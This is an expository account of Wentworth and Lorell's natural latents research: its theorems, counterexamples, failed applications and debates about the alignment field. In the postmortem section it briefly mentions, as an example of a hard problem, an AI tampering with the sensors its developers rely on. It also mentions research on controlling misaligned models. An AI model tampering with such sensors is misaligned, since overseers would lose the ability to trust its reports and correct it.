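If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent contains the other's information about the system. The latents can still differ in irrelevant ways. For example, Bob's might also include the rainfall in Honolulu on a particular day. In June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell added a proof that if the observations almost completely determine both latents, each latent almost completely determines the other.

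### What the error bound changed

The 2023 reviewers had complained that Wentworth's theorems held only in the infinite limit. The natural latents theorem applies to finite systems, such as 50 coin flips, and small errors in its assumptions lead to only small errors in its conclusion. Researchers can therefore measure how far a real system departs from the assumptions and calculate how much to trust the conclusion.

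Wentworth and Lorell worked through a harder case in which the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Alice and Bob each flip the coin 1,000 times and note whether they got mostly heads or mostly tails. They nearly always agree, unless the chance of heads is within about 0.03 of one half. The redundancy error is 0.058 bits, the average uncertainty about Alice's majority for someone who sees only Bob's flips. From this, Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the coin's true bias contains everything the majority reveals about the flips, to within 0.12 bits. A more careful calculation, which they leave as an exercise, halves this to 0.058 bits, and the proof by mutual information gives that figure directly.

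In this case, the majority result is redundant but not a natural latent, because it leaves out too much to make the batches independent. If you know only that Alice and Bob both got mostly heads, and then learn that Alice got 900, you should expect Bob to have about 900 too.

The bound is weaker for systems with many parts, because the errors add up across them. For example, it is poor if you treat each of 1,000 rolls of a die as a separate part. Wentworth and Lorell advise dividing the rolls into two groups of 500 and applying the two-part theorem. This works well for a die because its rolls are interchangeable, but for a forest or a machine someone has to choose the groups, so the earlier objection about how to choose the variables still applies.

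### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only if a natural latent exists, and many systems have none. Two single flips of a coin with an unknown bias have no good natural latent, because the flips are independent given the bias but neither is enough to estimate it. Two parts X₁ and X₂ have an exact natural latent only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, as in the Telephone Theorem, and the parts are independent given that shared value. If every combination of values is possible, an exact natural latent exists only when the parts are already independent, and it carries no information. Even 25 flips can all land against the bias, so the bias is only ever an approximate natural latent.

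A natural latent can also be very long. For two copies of a long random file, the natural latent is the entire file. The theorem therefore does not support abstractability, the claim that short summaries exist.

The redundancy condition may not suit everyday objects either. As one reader later pointed out, you can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. Requiring every part to reveal the latent is therefore too strict for a dog divided into atoms, but it is too lax to require only that you can ignore one atom, because you can ignore a great many and still recognise the dog. A compromise would be to require that most random samples of 2% of the atoms are enough, but this fails in contrived cases where information is coded so that any 2% of the parts reveal it and any smaller share reveals nothing. Wentworth and Lorell were already working on this problem.

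The theorem also doesn't show that trained networks use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give two plausible but informal reasons to expect that they do. A system with limited capacity to pass information along should favour the smallest summary that still lets it predict one part from another. A system that must work even when some of its inputs are wrong should rely on information that appears in many of them.

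Even if a network contains the information, it may be hard to find. A later reviewer of the December post observed that a mind with plenty of computing power might drop the concept "tree" and keep a complete catalogue of kinds of tree. The theorem would still hold, because anyone could work out the general concept from the catalogue, but researchers looking inside the mind for a single variable that meant "tree" would not find one. The reviewer also noted that the theorem requires the two minds to observe nearly the same things and hold the same beliefs about them.

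The theorem also doesn't provide an efficient way to find natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured in December that if a system has a natural latent, a simple version of redrawing might produce one. You replace every part at once with a random value, chosen according to its probabilities given all the other parts. With two batches of 25 flips, the new batches would have a different order of heads and tails, but you could still tell from them which coin was flipped.

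In June 2024, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* proved a similar result, that the errors of the redrawn latent are within a known bound of the best that any latent can achieve. If the redrawn latent turns out to be a poor natural latent, researchers can conclude that no very good one exists. But they still need to know the probabilities of each part given the rest, which are very hard to calculate for a large realistic system.

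The December post also returned to the maximum-entropy formula, whose proof Wentworth had withdrawn in early 2023. Physicists' natural latents often have this form, and the standard Hammersley-Clifford theorem would yield it. But that theorem requires every combination of values to be possible, while exact natural latents require some combinations to be impossible. Wentworth and Lorell left the formula as a conjecture.

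### The tiny-mixtures counterexample

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. Two real minds never do, so Wentworth and Lorell hoped to prove that when the predictions are close, the natural latents are also close. In June 2024, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* showed that this is false if closeness means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The counterexample uses a cable that takes in a million random bits, X₁, and outputs X₂. If the cable works, X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, and the natural latent is the whole million-bit message. If the cable is broken, X₂ is noise unrelated to X₁, so the natural latent is empty.

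Alice is almost certain that the cable works, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion, to its being broken. Bob is almost certain that it is broken, and gives the same tiny probability to its working. If P₀ describes the working cable and Q₀ the broken one, their predictions are:

P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰)·P₀ + 2⁻⁵⁰·Q₀

Q = 2⁻⁵⁰·P₀ + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰)·Q₀

The divergence between P and Q is only about 50 bits in either direction, because neither person rules out what the other believes. Yet each has an excellent natural latent, and the two are completely different:

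- Alice's latent is the message X₁. It satisfies mediation exactly. It fails redundancy only if the cable is broken, when she would lose a million bits, so her average error is 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰, or about a billionth of a bit.
- Bob's latent is empty. It satisfies redundancy exactly, because anyone can work out a constant from anything. Its mediation error is the information that Bob expects the two ends to share, which is also about a billionth of a bit.

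A difference of 50 bits in the predictions therefore produces a difference of a million bits in the latents. A longer message and a slightly smaller probability can make the difference between the latents arbitrarily large while both remain nearly perfect.

Wentworth and Lorell considered three ways to repair the theory. They could replace the Kullback-Leibler divergence with another measure of closeness, but they wanted to connect the theory with thermodynamics, and the divergence suits that purpose. They could assume that the environment has one true set of probabilities and that both minds look for latents that are natural under it. Or they could require natural latents to remain natural when a mind changes its beliefs about the cable.

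The third idea partly worked. If Alice and Bob both use redrawn latents, their latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the message. But Alice and Bob now agree, to within about 100 bits on average, on what any given value of the latent would imply. In July, Wentworth and Lorell proved that this kind of agreement holds in general, though they called their bound mediocre because it grows with the number of parts.

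### Whether real minds would differ this way

Several readers doubted that the counterexample was a problem. One argued that a small amount of evidence should sometimes transform a person's concepts. In this reader's example, a short paper reporting one decisive experiment could lead neuroscientists to describe the whole brain in new terms, even though the paper contains far less information than a brain. Another reader compared the case to a phase change, where a small push has a large effect, and thought such cases were acceptable if rare.

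A third reader was more concerned, because alignment researchers want to be sure that an AI and a person mean the same thing by a concept, and the counterexample shows that observing the same things and making predictions that are similar by this measure isn't enough. The reply was that Alice and Bob are not similar, since one expects a perfect copy and the other expects noise. An AI's training data and a person's experience probably don't differ in this way, and may be close by some better measure. Another suggestion was that a sensible mind would keep two sets of concepts, one for each kind of cable, and track the probability of each, instead of forming one set for the mixture. People usually do this when they have two incompatible theories.

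In October 2024, *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* still described tiny mixtures as the main remaining loophole, but noted that two agents could in principle settle such a disagreement by experiment. Alice and Bob could easily test the cable this way. One mismatched bit would convince Alice that the cable was broken, while each matching bit would double the odds that it works, so 50 matches in a row would bring Bob to even odds and 100 would make him as confident as Alice was at the start.

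This is a good answer for the cable, because both people can check what they disagree about. It is less reassuring for a powerful AI and its developers, who might disagree about a situation that has not yet arisen, such as people's reaction to a technology that doesn't exist. None of the participants had data on how real AI systems' predictions differ from people's, so they could not settle how often the problem would occur.

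### Latents that survive a change of weights

In August 2024, Wentworth and Lorell proved a more positive result about mixtures. They had been asking what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car. Redness might be a natural latent over the parts of the marker and also over the parts of the car, but the theory did not yet connect the two.

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* starts with several sets of probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, for the same variables. For example, P₁ might describe images of cars and P₂ images of markers. The mixture is

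P = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + …

where the weights α are positive and add up to 1. The theorem is that if a latent variable is approximately natural for the mixture, and its errors stay the same when the weights change slightly, then it is also approximately natural for each P separately. If the error for the mixture is ε, the error for the j-th component is at most ε/αⱼ.

The proof for redundancy is short. The mixture's error is at least the weighted average of the components' errors, and no error is negative, so no component's weighted error can exceed the mixture's error. Mediation is harder to prove because parts that are independent in a mixture may be dependent in each component. The proof for mediation therefore needs the errors to stay the same when the weights change.

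A reader illustrated the theorem with a trading firm that averages the predictions of several models of the stock market. Suppose that, in the averaged predictions, share prices are independent given some set of "market factors", and either half of the shares is enough to estimate these factors. If both conditions still hold as the firm adjusts the weights, then they hold for every model in the average. If one of the models produced random prices, the conditions would fail when the weights changed.

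Alice's latent fails this test. If the weight on the broken cable rose from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 1%, her redundancy error would rise from a billionth of a bit to about 10,000 bits. Because the formula ε/αⱼ divides by the weight, a tiny weight can allow a large error even when ε is small. Dividing Alice's error by 2⁻⁵⁰ gives a million bits, which is exactly her latent's error when the cable is broken.

The theorem thus gives researchers a way to recognise latents that would not lead them into this trap. It doesn't show that such latents exist for redness or any other human concept, and the August post left the connection with redness for later work.

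### Two Solomonoff inductors in a bar

All of these results require a set of probabilities over variables that someone has already chosen. In July 2024, *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* extended the theory to raw data and computer programs. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised predictor, which no real computer could run, that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives the most weight to the shortest.

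In the story, a customer and a bartender are both Solomonoff inductors. The customer, who is in a foreign bar, points at another patron's unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender points to a picture on the menu to check, and serves the drink the customer expected. The two must already have divided the world into categories in much the same way, like babies who learn the word "apple" from an example or two. Standard theory doesn't explain this, because it treats the shortest program as a black box, and the categories are part of the program's internal structure.

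Let x₁ to xₙ be strings of bits, each describing one drink. The two conditions become conditions on the length of programs:

- Mediation: a shared string Λ and individual strings φ₁ to φₙ together form a shortest description of all the data, where a fixed computer produces each xᵢ from Λ and φᵢ.
- Redundancy: for each drink on its own, Λ and some individual string form a shortest description of that drink.

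Suppose each drink's description consists of the same million random bits followed by a million random bits of its own. Setting Λ to the shared million bits satisfies both conditions, because the shortest way to describe all the drinks together is to store those bits once, and any single drink's description must also include them. Leaving some of them out of Λ would break mediation, since every φᵢ would have to repeat the missing bits. Redundancy would fail if Λ included bits that belong to only one drink, since they would be wasted when describing any other.

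The theorem is that if two strings both approximately satisfy the conditions, a short program can convert either one into the other. The customer and the bartender have therefore found the same category, even if they store it differently. To handle several kinds of drink, they try to divide the drinks into groups so that each group has its own natural latent and the groups have nothing in common. If such a division exists, it is approximately unique.

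This version removes the need for the customer and the bartender to agree on probabilities, but it adds strong assumptions. They see the same drinks, already separated into individual items, and run their programs on the same kind of computer with the same background knowledge. The shared background knowledge is especially important because real drinks from different groups have much in common, including the glass and the liquid. The groups can be independent only if both minds already know everything that drinks share. The post's best guess is that this background knowledge is also organised into natural latents.

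A later reviewer found it encouraging that the idea worked in such a different setting, since this suggests that natural latents are more than a side effect of using Bayes nets. The reviewer also pointed out that the post contained no rigorous example and no proof that such latents exist, and proposed building an example from a fixed program and many random inputs. The reviewer further objected that people's categories depend partly on what they care about. A customer who is allergic to nuts will divide the drinks differently from one who isn't, and the length of a description cannot represent this.

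### The hoped-for grand theorem

Natural latents were meant to be half of a larger result. Wentworth divided the theoretical work in two in the version of *The Plan* he published on 29 December 2023. One line of research, which includes natural latents, would identify the structures in an environment that count as natural abstractions. The other would identify the natural units inside a trained or evolved system, meaning the parts that researchers should treat as representing something. Wentworth's best guess was that singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that applies to neural networks, had the right approach to the second line, though he was not convinced its researchers had found all the right definitions.

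He hoped that the two lines of work would lead to a "grand theorem" that training or evolution tends to make certain structures inside a system match the natural abstractions in its environment. Interpretability researchers would then know which parts of a network to examine and what each one stands for. Because the theorem would apply to brains as well as networks, they would also have a justified way to translate between a network's concepts and a person's.

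The theorem would also make possible the abstraction thermometer, which Wentworth now called a "pragmascope". Researchers would train a network on some environment, find the internal structures that the theorem picks out, and translate them into a standard, human-readable form. He thought such a tool could transform philosophy, because he estimated that 60 to 80% of philosophy consists of finding precise definitions for concepts people already use.

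An experiment from a few years earlier shows why the second line was hard. Wentworth had taken a set of equations that biologists had fitted to the way *E. coli* finds food and searched them for a naive Bayes model, in which one hidden variable makes several observations independent. The search involved only linear equations, so he could run it on the real system. But the solution was numerically unstable because far too many different models fitted the equations about equally well. Wentworth concluded that his definition of an internal model lacked an essential constraint. One candidate was that the model's variables must correspond to real things in the cell's surroundings, and he needed a theory of abstraction to say what that means.

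By mid-2024, the first line of research had a definition that allowed for error and a theorem about when two minds' concepts must match. Wentworth and Lorell had no comparable result for the second line, so they could not derive from theory where in a network to look for a natural latent. They still tried to apply the idea, and one of their projects that year was an image editor.

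## 2024: The attempts to put natural latents to practical use

By the end of 2023, Wentworth believed that natural latents had basically solved the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics, its poor handling of approximation. He and Lorell therefore turned to the gap between theory and practice. They wanted to build a product because its users would notice where the theory failed, and their feedback would help improve it.

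### An image editor

Wentworth and Lorell chose to build an image editor and worked on it for three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024. An image generator is a neural network that calculates each picture from a large set of internal variables. The two planned to find the natural latents inside a standard generator and let users edit those latents.

The theory suggests why such edits might feel natural. In a photograph of two people, the position of one person's head affects the patches that show the hair, the face, the collar and the shadow on the wall. Someone could estimate the position from several groups of patches, so the position comes fairly close to satisfying redundancy. The position also accounts for much of what these patches have in common, as mediation requires. An editor that changed only this variable should move the hair, face and shadow together and leave the other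 person unchanged. Wentworth acknowledged that similar tools already existed, but hoped natural latents would match human concepts better than the variables those tools used.

Even a correct theory usually needs many rounds of trial and error before it works in practice. Wentworth and Lorell tried to "speedrun" this process by taking the easiest and hackiest option at each step. They doubted this would be enough, but expected to learn something useful even if it failed.

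The editor did not work very well, and they learned very little from it. By the end of 2024, both considered the project "a pretty major mistake".

### Why the failure settles so little

Wentworth and Lorell expected their shortcuts to fail even if the theory was right, so a failure would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortcuts had a 10% chance of producing a good editor if the theory is right and a 2% chance if it is wrong. Someone who was 50% confident in the theory would become 83% confident after a success, but would drop only to 48% after a failure.

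The theory has formulas for how far a variable falls short of mediation and redundancy, and measuring these errors could have made the failure informative. If a variable had very small errors on both, but changing it smeared the two faces together, that would be evidence that natural latents don't match human concepts. If every variable had large errors, either the search had missed the natural latents or the network had none. Wentworth's account of the project doesn't include these measurements. The failed Game of Life calculation in 2022 had left the same ambiguity.

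The project is better evidence about how hard it is to put the theory into practice. Wentworth had warned in 2022 that if theory moved fast and practice moved slowly, it could mean the theory was losing touch with reality. Jenner, one of the 2023 reviewers, reminded him of this. Jenner expected much of the difficulty to be in getting good results for deep learning, and did not think more theorems about other settings would help much with that, but he gave Wentworth credit for working on image generators again.

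Wentworth answered that the gap had been about as hard to cross as he expected. He was more worried about the opposite mistake, in which researchers learn a lot about current networks that doesn't apply to later ones. For example, a later system might in effect simulate a society of people talking to one another. Facts about how an ordinary language model handles text might still be true of that system but be of little use for understanding its effects on the world. This concern is a reason to want a general theory, but the theory still needs to be tested on at least one real network.

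### Fluid mechanics

After the editor, Wentworth and Lorell spent a few months on smaller, mostly theoretical projects, including the Solomonoff version of natural latents, an account of corrigibility based on tools, and a model of what kind of thing human values are. They also spent several weeks trying to apply natural latents to fluid mechanics.

A program that simulates a fluid usually divides space into a grid of small cells. Halving the spacing gives eight times as many cells and usually requires twice as many time steps, so the amount of computation rises about sixteenfold. Air flowing past an aircraft contains eddies of many sizes, and the smallest are too fine to simulate over the whole aircraft. Engineers therefore simulate the large eddies directly and use separate formulas for the average effect of the small ones. They have to work out which averages matter and write the code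 for each level.

Wentworth hoped that natural latents could do this automatically. For each region of the fluid, a program would find the few numbers that matter to distant regions and discard the rest. Ideally, the resulting simulator would be so much more accurate than existing ones with the same computing power that it would make them all obsolete.

This would have been a clearer test than the image editor, because researchers can measure a fast simulation's error by comparing it with a slow, detailed one. But by December 2024 the work had produced nothing notable, and Wentworth said that this project, too, had a considerable gap between theory and practice.

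In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth pointed out that natural latents may show which variables belong in a system's high-level laws but reveal little about the laws themselves. This gap probably matters for a simulator, which needs both. Knowing that mass, momentum and energy are the right summary of a region is of little use without a rule for how they change over time.

One reader asked why the program did not start with artificial life or computational biology, where researchers already work between theory and real systems. Wentworth agreed that biology was one of the main fields where his tools should apply. But he thought most of the work he had seen there was impressive simulations or loose talk about communication and coordination, with little general theory he could use.

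At the end of 2024, he and Lorell were working on a second project with an image generator, and he said they might write more about it later. *The Plan − 2025 Update* does not mention the project.

### Pixels or words

By then, most interpretability researchers were studying large language models, which Wentworth thought was a mistake. He used image generators because he wanted to learn which patterns in the physical world a network picks up. He therefore preferred data as close to that world as possible, and text is already someone's high-level description. He argued that researchers can say little about how a network represents patterns until they know what kinds of pattern exist. Many researchers were looking for "sparse features", concepts of which only a few are active at a time, and he expected these to be only one kind of pattern among several.

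An interpretability researcher asked what made pixels more basic than words. A network trained on text also builds complex patterns from simple ones, starting with pairs of words and reaching questions and Monty Python references, much as an image network starts with edges and reaches dog fur. Wentworth answered that he cared about physical people and dogs. A researcher who studies a language model might learn how often "human" and "dog" appear together, but would still have to work out what this implies about real people and dogs. In an image generator trained on photographs, a relation between the two might directly show where dogs tend to be when people are near.

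The researcher replied that interpretability was not yet advanced enough for this difference to matter. Researchers were asking why networks become modular, how they correct errors in their own activity, and whether a measure of a network's complexity equals the sum of the measures for its separate circuits. The answers are probably much the same for any realistic training data. Wentworth saw this as part of the problem, because researchers were studying things inside the network while safety depends on how those things relate to the world outside. He blamed the focus on language models for making that relationship seem such a remote concern.

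Other commenters thought he had the comparison backwards. They argued that a picture is a grid of colours that depends on the camera's angle and the lighting, whereas text is already sorted into concepts that people understand. A system can reason immediately from the words "that is a chair", but it has to process the pixels of a picture before it can reason about the chair. Wentworth answered that this processing was one of the main things he wanted to understand. Another reader supported him, observing that many of people's most robust concepts are nouns. A language model receives these ready-made in its input, so nobody can learn from it how a mind would form them.

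The most practical objection was that interpretability methods often seem to work better on larger and more capable language models, possibly because their internal representations are better organised. One researcher suspected instead that larger models are harder to interpret. Another thought the methods work best in a middle range, since very weak models don't work in recognisable ways and very strong ones may contain a huge number of fine-grained concepts. One commenter suggested trying the program's ideas on an absurdly oversized image model, but expected that money might be a problem.

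Images suit Wentworth's question because a researcher can compare what a network represents with a scene that anyone can look at. They are less suited to his ultimate goal, retargeting the search, because that requires concepts such as what a user intends, and photographs contain much less information about intentions than about dogs. Complete success with images would therefore support the hypothesis for physical objects but leave the harder concepts untested.

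### A postmortem of the field

Wentworth had long hoped that alignment researchers would settle on a shared paradigm. In December 2024, he declared this hope "basically dead" in *The Field of AI Alignment*. The essay refers to the joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth thought most of the field was "streetlighting", or working on problems because they were easy, whether or not human survival depended on solving them.

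Wentworth gave two explanations. One is a selection effect. Suppose Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to report what it really knows, while Bob works on training AIs to debate each other before a human judge. Alice sees that she has made no headway and leaves for another field. Bob gets small but visible results, so he carries on and his funders keep supporting him. After many such cases, the people who remain are mostly working on tractable problems. He also thought AI companies similarly favoured easy answers, because a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI will prefer a safety expert whose theory permits racing.

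The other explanation is that people flinch away from hard problems. A newcomer might see that an AI could tamper with the sensors its developers rely on, and wonder how to align it without trusting those sensors. The newcomer finds no way to start, turns to an easier problem, and then comes up with a reason why that one is useful. Wentworth blamed a recruitment system that relied on student clubs, and argued that the hard problems required roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist. He wanted people with that skill to form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

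Wentworth assumed in the essay that most of the field is streetlighting, and linked to older posts for the arguments. He apologised for speculating about his colleagues' thinking without answering their objections. A later reviewer replied that much of what he described was a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on, and thought he was wrong about the technical background of the researchers trained by MATS. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised in the essay, was flattered but thought it was silly to dismiss nearly all other alignment research. Another reviewer found the account of recruitment and flinching insightful, but thought people can also do excellent work by following their curiosity.

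One commenter instead attributed the success of physicists to experiments. A good theory in physics is hard to invent, but experiments can then show whether it is right. Where physicists lack such experiments, as with string theory, they argue for decades about whether the work is worthwhile. On this view, alignment theory needs better tests more than it needs cleverer people, and the image editor illustrates the difficulty. Wentworth's selection effect could also apply to theorists. His and Lorell's most visible results in 2024 were theorems, while their attempts at applications produced little. He allows that the easiest work may sometimes be the right work, so a steady output of theorems does not show whether they chose well.

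Interest in the program had also declined. Jenner thought people discussed natural abstractions much less than in early 2023. He suggested that Wentworth was writing less about them and no longer mentored for MATS, while other work had attracted a lot of excitement. This included tests of what AI systems can do, methods for using an AI safely even if it is misaligned, and experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. A later retrospective, *What just happened?*, describes a "pragmatic alignment" paradigm that helped the three leading AGI companies advance in the name of safety. If that is right, the field acquired a very different paradigm from the one Wentworth had hoped for.

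### The odds and the pace

Losing this hope made Wentworth think a good outcome was less likely. In 2021 he had given his plan a better than even chance of working in time. In December 2024 he had no firm number for the chance of a good outcome, but said it was "definitely below 50%". He and Lorell now assumed they would have to do more of the work themselves, with help from a few people on narrow projects.

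Earlier in 2024, the two had estimated that they would need to be roughly three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. If the work had to fit into the five years left on the original schedule, it would take 15 to 20 years at their existing pace. One reader assumed that the estimate allowed about ten years, which would mean 30 to 40 years at that pace.

Wentworth pointed out that he and Lorell had achieved far more than he would have expected in 2020 from only two people. He estimated that working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive, so they needed roughly one more gain of that size. He thought this was very plausible, especially if they could get regular feedback from experiments. But they had built the image editor to provide this kind of feedback, and it had failed to do so.

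*The Plan − 2025 Update* gives no new odds and does not report whether the gain occurred. One commenter, who had not followed the work closely since the summer of 2024, recalled the earlier figure and saw too little progress to match it. The commenter attributed this to Wentworth and Lorell jumping from a few examples to a general theory of abstraction, when they should have studied many particular concepts and generalised slowly. For example, the commenter thought natural latents lump together individual objects, such as one particular tree, with categories, such as trees in general. Another commenter compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas.

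### Ten years or three

In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before they answer, were causing much excitement. Wentworth's forecast for AI in general had two branches, depending on whether models of this kind would reach "criticality", the point at which an AI can improve itself without human help and in more than narrow ways.

His median guess was that they would not, though he was not very confident. In that case, AGI would probably require one more advance as important as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and would be about ten years away. He also expected an AI winter, a collapse in funding and enthusiasm, "in the next year or so". If the excitement was justified, criticality was probably two to three years away, which meant between late 2026 and late 2027.

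The winter did not come, which is evidence against the slow branch because Wentworth thought a winter likely in that branch. The evidence is fairly weak, since investors can stay enthusiastic for years about a technology that falls short of their hopes.

It is too early to judge the fast branch, because its window runs to late 2027. One commenter on the postmortem expected models like o1 and o3 to do well only where answers are easy to check and training data is easy to get, as in mathematics and programming. The commenter gave even odds that AI would outperform people on benchmarks in those two fields by 2028, and thought this would speed up AI research without immediately causing an explosion in AI's abilities. On that view, such models could be extremely useful and still fall short of criticality, which requires more than narrow self-improvement.

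In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth said he would continue with basic theory until very late, even if the fast branch is right and little time remains. He thinks people would then have to hand much of alignment research over to AI systems, and would need to understand the problem well enough to tell real progress from work that only looks convincing.

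## 2025 to 2026: A theorem on translating concepts, and a change of focus

In September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published *Natural Latents*, a paper about when one mind can be certain that another mind has its concepts. This is difficult because two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell wanted a condition that Alice could check in her own model, without looking inside Bob's. The condition would guarantee that her latent variable is a function of his, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of Alice's.

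### The translation theorem

Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, and agree on where one observation ends and the other begins. Each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation, which means the observations are independent given that variable. Alice and Bob may disagree about everything else.

The redundancy condition is stricter than the one from December 2023, which required each observation alone to give as much information about the latent as both together, even if that was only enough for a rough estimate. Now each observation alone has to determine the latent's value. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies this condition and mediation a *deterministic natural latent*, and they call the older kind *stochastic*.

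If Alice's latent Λᴬ is an exact deterministic natural latent, it is a function of Bob's latent Λᴮ. The proof needs only basic probability:

1. Either observation fixes Alice's latent, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ with Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
2. Suppose Bob's latent has the value b. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given b, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent given b too.
3. Let p be the probability, given b, that f₁(X₁) has some value v. Since f₂(X₂) always has the same value, the probability that both equal v is also p. But they are independent, so this probability must be p·p.
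4. Hence p = p², which means that p is 0 or 1. Once b is known, one value of Alice's latent is certain and all the others are impossible.

Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they are constant. The 2023 theorem also had to assume that the two latents were independent given the observations. This independence now follows because the observations determine Alice's latent.

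### An example with three bits

Let S, A and B be three independent coin flips. The first observation is the pair (S, A) and the second is (S, B). Alice's latent is S. Each observation includes S, and A and B are independent given S.

Bob can choose any latent that makes the two observations independent:

| Bob's latent | Information the observations still share | Does it determine S? |
|---|---|---|
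| S | None | Yes |
| The whole first observation, (S, A) | None | Yes |
| A, and whether A matches S | None | Yes |
| A alone | 1 bit | No |
| Whether A matches S | 1 bit | No |

The third choice stores S in a disguised form, but anyone can still recover it. The last two choices neither determine S nor explain why the observations agree about it, so the theorem excludes them.

Suppose Alice had used the pair (S, A) instead. That pair also satisfies mediation, but if Bob's latent is (S, B), nobody can work out A from Bob's latent.

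Wentworth and Lorell use the same idea to prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. X₁ satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn more about it from X₂, and the same holds with the two swapped. Bob could therefore use either one as his latent. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could choose, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. They therefore claim that their conditions are the most general possible "absent further constraints".

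The qualification matters because the proof depends on the possibility that Bob memorises an entire observation. A real mind has limited memory and might never do this. If Alice knew enough about how Bob's mind works, a weaker condition might suffice.

### How far the guarantee extends

The theorem allows for errors in both conditions. Let m be the mediation error of Bob's latent, and let r₁ and r₂ be the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent after seeing only X₁ or only X₂, respectively. Given Bob's latent, at most m + r₁ + r₂ bits of uncertainty remain about Alice's. In the three-bit example, suppose the copy of S in the second observation is wrong 1% of the time. Then r₁ is zero and r₂ is 0.08 bits. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly, it therefore leaves at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about S. It leaves the full 0.08 bits if he memorises the second observation.

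The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions. The tiny-mixtures counterexample had already shown that two people's natural latents can be completely different when their predictions differ only slightly, at least by the program's measure of difference. In a discussion of the theory, a reader suggested that an AI could gather information about something people can't observe, and that people could then read the quantity they care about from the AI's latent. One of the two authors agreed with the idea but warned that the theory had no result for approximate agreement, apart from partial substitutes such as the Solomonoff version. Another obstacle, according to the reader, is that people often care about things that no ordinary sensor can settle.

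Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that scientists could use the theorem to check whether their concepts will survive the next scientific revolution. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory fully explains how they interact, then any natural latent in the old theory must be a function of the new theory's variables. Their example of such continuity is Newton's theory of gravity, which general relativity reproduces in the appropriate limit. But Newton's predictions differ slightly from Einstein's, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover this example.

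Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. Jenner and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a mind might store information in a scrambled form that is practically impossible to unscramble, and a scrambled copy of S would satisfy the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell describe the result as translatability "in principle" and leave the agents to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

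They expect natural latents to exist in systems that have both slow and fast parts. For example, shuffling a pack of cards many times randomises the order but doesn't change which cards are in the pack. You can see which cards are in it by looking either before or after the shuffling, and once you know that, knowing the old order doesn't help you predict the new one. The set of cards is therefore a natural latent between the two times.

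### The $500 problem

About a year earlier, Wentworth and Lorell had written a paper on natural latents for the proceedings of the ILLIAD conference. In the post that accompanied the new *Natural Latents*, they called the earlier paper "mediocre", mainly because it used stochastic latents, which required an awkward caveat on every result. They had known the deterministic version was cleaner, but had feared it would apply to fewer real systems.

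A reader illustrated the difference with a bathroom, where the temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. If you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about your skin from the mirror. If you know only whether the mirror is foggy, you learn little more about the temperature from your skin. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent, but not a deterministic one, because you can't work out the exact temperature from a foggy mirror. A deterministic latent might record only whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror. Another reader noted that this works only if goose pimples appear in roughly the same range.

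Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that if a system has a good stochastic natural latent, it also has a deterministic one that is nearly as good. The exact case is easy to prove, because an exact stochastic natural latent is always a deterministic one with irrelevant noise added. In April 2025, they offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case, and in May they offered another bounty for a related problem.

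One participant's example shows why the approximate case is harder. Each of 32 coins is labelled with a different five-digit binary number, from 00000 for a coin that never lands heads to 11111 for one that always does, and the chance of heads rises in equal steps of about 3.2 percentage points. One coin is picked at random and flipped in two batches of 200. Its full label satisfies mediation exactly, but the label can't be inferred reliably from one batch, because the typical error in the share of heads is up to 3.5 percentage points.

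The first digit, which shows whether the coin favours heads or tails, is much easier to guess, but it does not make the batches independent. If you know only that the coin favours heads, and you see 150 heads in the first batch, you should expect about 150 in the second too. Keeping more digits reduces the mediation error but increases the uncertainty about the latent. A proof along these lines would have to show that there is always an acceptable number of digits to keep.

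### A proof and its retraction

On 22 August 2025, after spending most of four months on the problem, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They closed the bounty and planned to largely abandon stochastic latents. They expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going forward".

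The proof had three stages. First, they replaced the latent with a random draw based on only one of the two observations, which made one of the redundancy conditions exact. Then they considered latents for which no error could be reduced without increasing another. Finally, they showed that merging all the values of such a latent that imply the same thing about the observations produces a simpler, deterministic latent.

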